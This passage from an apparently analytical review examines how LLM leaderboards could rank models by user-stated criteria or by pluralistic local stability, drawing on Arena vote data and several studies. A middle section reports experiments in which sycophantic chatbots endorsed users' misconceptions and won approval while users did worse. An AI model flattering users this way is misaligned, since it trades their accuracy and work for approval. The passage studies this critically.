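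The second piece of evidence comes from comparing the criteria behind winning and losing answers. A program split all the criteria into two groups by meaning, and the researchers checked whether the groups matched winners and losers. The match scored 0.001, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the program splits the criteria along the largest difference in their meaning, which could be the difference between stories and advice. In that case, a general preference for detail would not show up.

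Other results suggest that people partly agree on what makes a good answer. Jia and colleagues found that seven ordinary reward models, which receive no criteria, predicted the actual votes 60% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) also found a strong general preference in Arena data for clear, thorough, accurate and concise answers. A default ranking is therefore a sensible starting point, even for someone who then changes the criteria.

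### What 97% accuracy measures

The four-billion-parameter version of the judge chose the answer that matched the criteria 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1. These are averages over four test sets without noise, built from topics or kinds of criteria that the judge had not seen in training. The table gives the results for new topics, including the noisy versions.

| Criteria given to the judge | Customisable reward model | GPT-4.1 |
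|---|---|---|
| Favour the answer the voter chose | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Favour the other answer | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| Favour the other answer, some criteria removed | 94.1% | 83.5% |
| Favour the other answer, irrelevant criteria added | 95.9% | 82.2% |
| Favour the other answer, some criteria replaced | 93.5% | 72.1% |

The first two rows show that GPT-4.1 made more than twice as many mistakes when the criteria went against the voter's choice, so it seems to lean towards the popular answer regardless of its instructions. A judge for personal rankings has to avoid this bias, and the trained judge did. However, some of its advantage probably comes from familiarity with GPT-4o's criteria, since it was trained on thousands of them and GPT-4.1 was not.

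"Accuracy" here means how often the judge picks the answer that GPT-4o meant its criteria to favour. GPT-4o wrote four or five criteria per case after reading both answers, whereas someone using the leaderboard might type one or two without having read any answers. When some criteria were removed, leaving about two per case, the judge's accuracy was 94%. That is encouraging, but GPT-4o had still tailored the remaining criteria to the pair of answers.

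The figure also leaves open whether users get answers they like better. Let $a$ be the share of pairs on which the judge follows the criteria, and $q$ the share on which the criteria favour the answer the user would really prefer. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the user's taste, the judge picks the user's preferred answer with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If a user's criteria pointed to the right answer 60% of the time, GPT-4.1 would pick that answer 58.4% of the time and the trained judge 59.5%, about one point more. If the criteria were right 70% of the time, GPT-4.1 would reach 66.8%. The quality of the criteria therefore matters far more than the difference between the judges, but Jia and colleagues ran no study with users, so they didn't measure how good users' criteria are.

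Jia and colleagues report that the ranking responds to opposite requests. The rankings for detailed and for concise answers have a Kendall correlation of −0.83, on a scale where −1 means exactly reversed. Of the 64 pairs of models without a tie in the published ranks, 59 switch places. They take this as a sign that the leaderboard is reliable. It shows that the judge can tell long answers from short ones, but a program that only counted words would do better, scoring −1.

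Subtler criteria would be a harder test. The ranking for a creative narrative tone agrees with the one for detailed analysis on 52 of the 64 pairs. The same models may be good at both, or the judge may treat elaborate writing as creative. Distinguishing these explanations would require human ratings of the stories.

### Choosing a model or instructing one

Jia and colleagues collected the models' answers in advance, using prompts that didn't include the user's criteria. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first for conciseness because it is brief by default. But a user who can state a criterion can also put it in the prompt, and a lower-ranked model might be just as brief when asked.

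Fradkin and colleagues tested such requests in their simulation based on Arena votes. For each of 100 simulated users, they turned the user's strongest tastes into up to four plain instructions, such as to be concise or to use tables, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting answers beat the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. Choosing the best of ten models' finished answers for each user won 65% of the time, and picking a model to suit the user and then instructing it won 72% of the time.

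Much of the gain from instructions came from adding links, which some simulated users valued highly whether or not the links worked. When links were given no value, instructions won 61% of the time and choosing among ten models won 64%. Even so, a single instruction to a good model gives a user much of what a custom ranking is meant to provide. A more useful leaderboard would give every model the user's criteria before it answers and then rank the results.

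### Do people know what they want before they see it?

Fixing the criteria first assumes that people can say what they will value. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine software practitioners tried to set criteria for checking whether a language model had correctly pulled the names of people, companies and other entities out of tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited before grading outputs as good or bad.

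Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to find them. Their criteria also changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two people began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable.

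Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because participants were adapting them to the behaviour of a particular model. If they are right, criteria written for today's models may miss faults in later models. But the study was small and covered a single task, and participants were checking one system's work rather than choosing between models.

Drift does not always improve the criteria, either. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay people in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria before and after reading a model's output, and had five language models do the same. The criteria changed, but all three groups also converged on features present in the output, which risks fitting the standard to a flawed answer. Experts often wrote their factual criteria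 after reading only the prompt. A dietitian, for example, knows to ask for an allergy warning without first seeing an answer that lacks one, so criteria written in advance can work well for people who know the subject.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether stated preferences predict choices among 1,396 participants in the PRISM dataset. They first rated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. People who rated a quality as more important did not, on average, give detectably more weight to text features meant to measure it. A general model with no information about the individual ordered 65.8% of new pairs of answers correctly. Four ways of adding stated priorities changed this accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points.

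Part of the problem was crude measurement, such as judging how factual an answer is by counting its numbers and names. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did tend to favour models that others associated with the qualities they had prioritised. This is encouraging for a leaderboard, which ranks models rather than single answers, but the effect was too small to improve predictions of individual choices.

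Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Such feedback was the only kind of personal information Chen and colleagues tried that clearly improved predictions, by 0.13 points. "Keep it under 200 words" is therefore probably a better criterion to give a leaderboard than "creative and inspiring", and people may find such a criterion easier to write after reading a few answers that are too long.

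People's own explanations of their past choices can also be unreliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 study of choice blindness, 50 people picked the better of two AI answers, and in some trials the researchers secretly swapped the answers before asking for a reason. Some participants didn't notice the swap and justified the answer they had rejected. GPT-4o's criteria are even less direct evidence of people's motives, because the model inferred those motives with no way to ask about them.

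### Criteria that reward appearances

An answer can also easily satisfy a criterion without doing what the user meant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives instructions for deliberately spoiling a criterion by making it depend on keywords, section headings, length or formatting that looks like citations. For example, "explains the side effects correctly" might become "has a section on side effects", which an answer could satisfy even if it got every side effect wrong.

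People also unknowingly judge one quality by another. In the PRISM data, participants saw longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. Someone who asks for "factual" answers may therefore be happy with a judge that picks long ones. Jia and colleagues' step-by-step criterion has the same weakness, since an answer can meet it with steps that don't work.

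A user could add the criterion "the steps must work", but the judge would then have to assess whether they do. Jia and colleagues chose prompts that don't require technical accuracy, and only 0.7% of GPT-4o's criteria concerned logic, so their results don't show that a small judge can check facts. They list mathematics and coding as future work.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

Even criteria that capture a user's taste perfectly can favour wrong answers if the user can't spot the errors. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model score answers for accuracy from 0 to 10 and found that accuracy influenced Arena votes most. All else equal, an average user preferred an answer scoring 7 to one scoring 3 73% of the time. But an answer scoring 10 beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time, slightly less than the 60% for an answer one standard deviation longer. They also estimated that 16%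 of users gave accuracy no weight, although the language model's scoring errors could explain some of that.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how this happens in conversations. Researchers checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. By contrast, an expert on Italian comics questioned a model until it made something up. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest the gap between preferred and correct answers depends on how much the user already knows.

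Flattery can widen the gap between how users rate a chatbot and how much it helps them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) had 24 novices debug machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The novices did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% didn't notice the difference in agreeableness. They did feel they had improved more with the chatbot that corrected them. Ranking by "helpful" would have put the two about level, while ranking by "offers alternative ideas" would have favoured the one that corrected them.

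In other studies, people preferred the agreeable system. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

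*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model with different instructions. After a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first still had the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

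Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't prove people prefer wrong answers. They measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone. Making the model more agreeable than usual didn't raise its ratings either. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) likewise found that moderate validation increased trust, while heavy flattery reduced it. People seem to like a moderate amount of agreement, which can still be more than is good for their work.

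### A standard that users can see

Defenders of stated criteria can reply that every ranking applies some standard, and that leaving it unstated doesn't improve it. Arena's votes combine thousands of unstated standards, including any taste the voters have for flattery. The rubric behind Arena-Hard and the adjustments in style control also reflect someone's view of quality. A person who types "concise" at least knows the criterion behind the ranking and can change it.

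This reply is most convincing when applied to flattery. Many people would ask a leaderboard for a model that points out the flaws in their argument, and few would ask for the one that praises them most, though they might vote for it. Writing the criterion in advance lets people choose by what they want on reflection, before a pleasant answer sways them.

Some evidence suggests that people can improve their criteria by seeing them applied. In *iRULER* (2026), participants used a tool to apply their own rubrics to writing samples, found logical flaws in the rubrics and sharpened the wording. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases added the patient's age to a criterion about blood loss after noticing that the same loss is more serious for a child. On this evidence, people can still write criteria despite criteria drift, but they should be able to revise them.

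However, a user who keeps revising the criteria until a favourite model comes first has learned nothing about the models, so the final ranking should use fresh prompts, as in the accountancy firm's test.

Users can also read a criterion more easily than they can check how the judge interprets it. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study could read and correct a check written as a few lines of code, but found checks by a language model harder to trust. A word limit is best checked by a program that counts words. For factual accuracy, *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, proposes a minimum standard based on objective tests instead of users' approval. A leaderboard could apply such a standard by removing models that make too many errors, then ranking the rest by the user's criteria.

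Researchers could easily test whether ranking models by users' stated criteria serves those users better. They could ask people for their criteria, then show them unlabelled answers to their own prompts from the default ranking's top model and from the top model for their criteria. About 400 comparisons would measure the second model's win rate to within five percentage points. The test should also include an answer from the default ranking's top model with the user's criteria added to the prompt. If users prefer that answer, a better prompt would help them more than a new ranking.

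## Pluralistic leaderboards: one ranking that represents different groups

Every personalised ranking needs something from the user, whether prompts, votes, a job title or stated criteria. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) requires none of these from them. It keeps one public ranking for everyone but computes it differently, so that the top places include a good model for every sizeable group of users. Each reader then tries the top few models and keeps the one they like best.

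### Two populations with identical votes

The argument starts with six models, called a to f, and two imaginary populations. In the divided population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse, so each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. In the varied population, ten equally large groups each have a different ranking. Half of all users like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best, while f comes fourth on everyone's list. Every pair of models still splits 60% to 40%.

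A Bradley-Terry fit uses only how often each model beats each of the others, so it produces the same scores for both populations, with model a first and model f last, about 120 points behind. If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the varied population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population find only the three models they like least, and all of them would rather have f.

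No other formula could separate the two populations using the same win totals, because those totals don't show which votes came from the same person. The people who prefer f to a all prefer f to b in the divided population, but none of them do in the varied population. Two votes from each person would be enough to tell these populations apart, but one vote each would not, however many people voted.

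This is one of several objections to the Bradley-Terry model from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two more. A model that beats every other model head to head may not rank first, and adding near-copies of a model can change the order of the others. A similar problem appeared in the earlier example of a combined ranking for a prompt history, where model B beat both A and C, but A ranked first once the weak model C was added.

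### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking whose top places leave no large group wishing for the same missing model. They use a condition called local stability. A set $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $x$ outside it,

$$P(\text{a user prefers } x \text{ to every model in } W) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for its top model, its top two, its top three and so on. The table applies this condition to the divided population by giving the largest share of users who would prefer the same model outside the top places to every model in them.

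| Top places | Share allowed | Order a, b, c, d, e, f | Order a, b, f, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The Bradley-Terry order fails from third place on. Moving f up to third fixes this, although 60% of users prefer each overtaken model to f.

The idea comes from *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017), which studies elections for committees. In one of its examples, 1,000 voters fill ten seats from 20 candidates, and 501 of them rank the candidates in the opposite order to the other 499. If every winner must have majority support against every loser, the 501 choose all ten. Aziz and colleagues think this suits a shortlist, such as the finalists for a prize, but not a parliament. A public leaderboard is like a parliament if its readers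 can each use a different model. The majority's ranking is more useful to a company that will buy one model for all its staff.

The condition doesn't restrict which model comes first, because the share allowed for one place is 100%. The order f, a, b, c, d, e also passes in the divided population, even though 60% of users like f least. Aziz and colleagues' own definition allows a share of only $1/(k+1)$. Under that rule a must come first, because 60% of users prefer it to any other model and only 50% is allowed. Model f must come second. Whether the minority's favourite is second or third therefore depends on a threshold chosen before anyone votes.

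Local stability also doesn't guarantee a large group more places than a small one. The order a, f, e, d, c, b passes too, because everyone's favourite is in the top two, even though the second choice of the 60% comes last. Stronger conditions would give bigger groups more places. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for one well-known condition of this kind, no algorithm can reliably check a set of $k$ models if each user ranks only $k$ models at a time. Local stability may be enough for a reader who needs just one good model.

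### Choosing models for the users left out

The algorithm adapts a method from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019). To fill $k$ places, it chooses about $k/2$ models, finds the users they serve badly, chooses about $k/4$ more models for those users, and repeats this until all the places are filled.

In the first round, the algorithm builds a lottery over sets of $k/2$ models so that, for any other model, at most $2/k$ of users on average prefer that model to every model in the set drawn. The algorithm then keeps one of these sets. It judges each set by a user's favourite model in it, and counts the user as satisfied if the kept set is at least as good for them as a quarter of the lottery's sets. The lottery always contains a set that leaves at most a quarter of users unsatisfied.

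Some satisfied users may still want a missing model more than anything in the kept set. But they must also prefer that model to at least a quarter of the lottery's sets. Since only $2/k$ of users do so on average, at most four times that share, $8/k$, can be in this position. The second round has half as many places, which doubles the bound, but concerns only a quarter as many users, so it adds $4/k$. The total over all rounds is at most

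$$\frac{8}{k} + \frac{4}{k} + \frac{2}{k} + \dots = \frac{16}{k}$$

which is 16 times the share that local stability allows.

The original method assumes every user supplies a complete ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues instead estimate who is satisfied from a sample of users, each of whom makes a limited number of comparisons. The factor rises to about 19 if the estimates may be off by 0.01, and to 39 if they may be off by 0.05. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to $k$, and tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 25.

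Two methods turn the sets into a ranking. The checkpoint method runs the algorithm for one place, then two, four, eight and so on, adding the new models to the list each time. Any top portion of the list then contains a stable set at least a quarter of its size, which raises the factor from 16 to 64. The one-at-a-time method adds one model per round for the users whom the list still serves poorly. It has no comparable guarantee but needs fewer comparisons from each person.

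### What the guarantee is worth

A share of users can't exceed 100%, so a bound of $16/k$ is uninformative for sets of 16 models or fewer. In *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024) make this point about the original method and prove better bounds. They also explain that exact local stability is sometimes impossible. For any $k$, there are populations in which every set of $k$ models leaves about $2/(k+1)$ of users wanting the same missing model. The table compares these limits.

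| Models in the set | Allowed by local stability | Unavoidable in some populations | Always achievable, by Charikar and colleagues' proof | Guaranteed by the algorithm, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 69% | no guarantee |
| 6 | 17% | 29% | 49% | no guarantee |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 37% | no guarantee |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 80% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 7% | 16% |

Charikar and colleagues prove that good sets exist but don't show how to find them from a few votes per person. For a full ranking, the checkpoint method's guarantee begins only after 64th place. Few people will try 64 models, so the case for using the method depends on its practical performance.

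### Simulated users

Haghtalab and colleagues tested their methods on simulated users, whose rankings are random variations on a ranking shared by their group. Users vary more when $\phi$, a number between 0 and 1, is higher, because each pair of models that a user orders differently from the group multiplies the probability of that user's ranking by $\phi$. With 20 models, 90% of a group's members share its favourite when $\phi$ is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.5 and 11% when it is 0.9.

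In the first experiment, the groups' rankings were random and there were as many groups as places to fill. The algorithm chose stable sets, but the top models in the Bradley-Terry ranking often did not form a stable set when $\phi$ was 0.1 or 0.5. Taking each group's favourite model worked when members mostly agreed, but failed when $\phi$ was 0.9 because few people shared their group's favourite.

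In the second experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest prompt categories from a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes. They treated each category as a group of users who shared that category's Bradley-Terry ranking, and used the category's share of votes as the group's size. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking was unstable at lengths four and five when $\phi$ was 0.1, and at length five when $\phi$ was 0.5. Both new rankings were stable at every length and every value of $\phi$.

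The published rankings suggest which users the Bradley-Terry order left out. It put a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in sixth place, although the preview led two categories that together made up 30% of the simulated users. When $\phi$ is 0.1, the preview would be the favourite of roughly 27% of all users. That exceeds the limits for the top four (25%) and top five (20%) but not the top three (33%), which matches where the ranking failed. The model in first place was a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a sample run, the one-at-a-time method represented these users by putting the preview second, so two versions of the same model took the top two places.

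The Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability, but this is weak evidence that it leaves out people with different needs. Local stability depends only on the order of a user's preferences, so someone who slightly prefers the preview counts as much as someone who finds all the top models useless.

The simulation also treats noisy category rankings as true preferences. The smallest categories each have 2% of the votes, or at most 2,800. With 20 models, that is at most 280 battles per model, which gives a margin of error of about ±40 points, enough to reorder many models by chance.

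More importantly, Arena's categories describe prompts rather than people. If everyone sent the same mix of coding, writing and medical prompts, there would be no separate groups of users to represent, even if the rankings differed greatly between categories. The simulation assumes that such groups exist, so it can't show that they do. Testing whether they exist would require many votes from each of many real people.

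A small independent project, *Pluralistic Leaderboards Explorer*, shows that dividing Arena votes into a different simulated population can make the original problem disappear. It sorted 20,000 of the same votes into 12 categories instead of 20, and also tried a small set of expert votes. The Bradley-Terry ranking was stable in all six settings, while each of the new methods failed in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro led nine of the 12 categories, so there was little disagreement for the Bradley-Terry ranking to leave out. On both sets of votes, the one-at-a-time method still left a smaller group dissatisfied than Bradley-Terry did when $\phi$ was 0.5. Most of these results come from single runs, and the expert set had only 605 usable battles, so they are not good evidence about which method is better.

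### Several votes from the same person

The new methods need far more votes per person than Arena usually gets. The table gives the numbers from single runs with 20 models.

| Task | Simulated users | Median comparisons per user | Most comparisons by one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a set of five | 18,540 | 38 | 98 |
| Ranking, checkpoint method | 39,080 | 24 | 95 |
| Ranking, one-at-a-time method | 74,150 | 5 | 45 |

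Ordinary sorting can fully rank 20 models with at most 69 comparisons, so the busiest simulated users answered more questions than learning their whole ranking would have required. The typical user answered fewer, and the reduction in questions would be larger on a leaderboard with hundreds of models. Arena has millions of votes, but its early users cast fewer than three each on average, so the difficulty would be getting enough votes from the same people.

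The methods also choose each pair of models based on the person's earlier answers and other people's, so Arena couldn't apply them to the votes it already has. It would have to change how it matches models and track each voter for at least a session.

### Does each person have one ranking?

Haghtalab and colleagues assume that each user has one fixed ranking and always votes according to it, but real people are less consistent. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% of cases where they had called it slightly better.

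Random inconsistency in votes can hide a dissatisfied group. If each vote matches the person's real preference with probability $p$, two votes on the same pair agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73.9% implies that $p$ is about 85%. In the divided population, someone who really prefers f to a, b and c would vote for f all three times with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%. The ranking would then look stable, because only about 24% of users would appear to prefer f to the top three, well under the one third allowed, when 40% really do. With the lower agreement for slight preferences, the apparent share falls to about 16%.

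On Arena, each battle usually has a new prompt and new answers, so a person may vote for f on a coding question and against it on a poem even though their preferences haven't changed. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating the task as part of the user's type, so that a programmer who also writes poetry counts as two users with different rankings. This makes the assumption more plausible but requires several votes from the same person on the same kind of task. It also doesn't account for random variation in a model's answers, which they leave to future work along with prompt-dependent preferences.

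Aiyer and Shao do allow for inconsistent votes, but they aim instead to rank models by average benefit to users, which depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% in the divided population gain one unit from having a instead of f, while the 40% gain two units from having f instead of a. The average gain from choosing f is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 units, so f should rank above a. One vote per person can't reveal this, even with unlimited voters, because it doesn't separate strong preferences from weak ones. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeated comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models. Going from a difference of 0.1 to 0.01 therefore adds about as many repeats as going from 0.01 to 0.001. But each voter still has to be willing to compare the same two models on the same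 task several times.

### Several winners or several rankings

Khalaf and colleagues choose a set of winners instead of producing a single ranking. They start from the maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability such that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed opponent. This solves the near-copy problem, because copies share their original's probability. But the lottery uses the same pooled win rates as Bradley-Terry, so in the divided population it picks model a every time and ignores the 40%.

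Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery instead maximises the win rate in the group it serves worst. In the divided population, it gives a and f a 50% chance each. When they grouped Arena's votes by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes not used to choose the lottery, the robust version also did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served ones. This test on Arena's votes is stronger evidence than a simulation. However, the groups have to be named in advance, whereas Haghtalab and colleagues' method can find an unlabelled group if its members vote often enough.

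Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings. They analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and counted a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the portfolio predicted it closely enough. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. But coverage can be high even if people vote at random, because a very confident ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every decisive vote. Rankings fitted to small groups also tend to be too confident, and they included groups with as few as 50 votes for 52 models. They found smaller differences between models in random groups of votes than in language groups, which suggests that language matters, but this rules out noise only if the random groups were just as small.

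### A shared ranking or a personal one

A pluralistic leaderboard can help people whose tastes don't show in their prompts. In the earlier example, Prompt-to-Leaderboard recommended the more thorough model even to the quarter of users who liked short answers. If all of those users preferred the same concise model to all others, a locally stable ranking would have to include it in the top five, because 25% is more than the one fifth allowed. They could then find it without describing their taste.

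Small groups do not get this help. A group that makes up 0.6% of users, the same as the share of Arena requests that involve SQL, would not be entitled to a place until the list had 167 places. Someone with an unusual task is therefore better served by a test on their own prompts, or by a prompt-conditioned ranking if there are enough votes on similar prompts.

Readers of a pluralistic leaderboard don't have to share their prompts or voting history, which matters to a hospital or law firm. Voters still give up some privacy, because the site must link each person's votes together. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also warns that a published ranking can reveal individual preferences even if the votes stay secret.

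A shared ranking is also easier to scrutinise, because developers, buyers and journalists can examine the same list and challenge its method. Nobody else sees a ranking made for one person, so if a vendor says that its model ranks first for a certain customer, a competitor may have no way to check.

The drawback is that readers still have to choose among the top models themselves. A user in the minority of the divided population who tries only the first model gets the one they like least. They have to try the top three to find f, and telling similar models apart can take dozens of blind comparisons. A personalised ranking is meant to make this choice for them, but the study of 115 users showed that it may have too little data to do so reliably.

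Readers could also no longer assume that the third-ranked model is the third best. In the divided population, f is third although most people prefer c, d and e to it, so a company choosing one model for everyone could pick badly by working down the list. The site could publish the ordinary Bradley-Terry score next to each position. It could also summarise the votes and prompts of the users for whom the algorithm added each model, so that the minority could find f by a label such as "preferred by people who want short answers".
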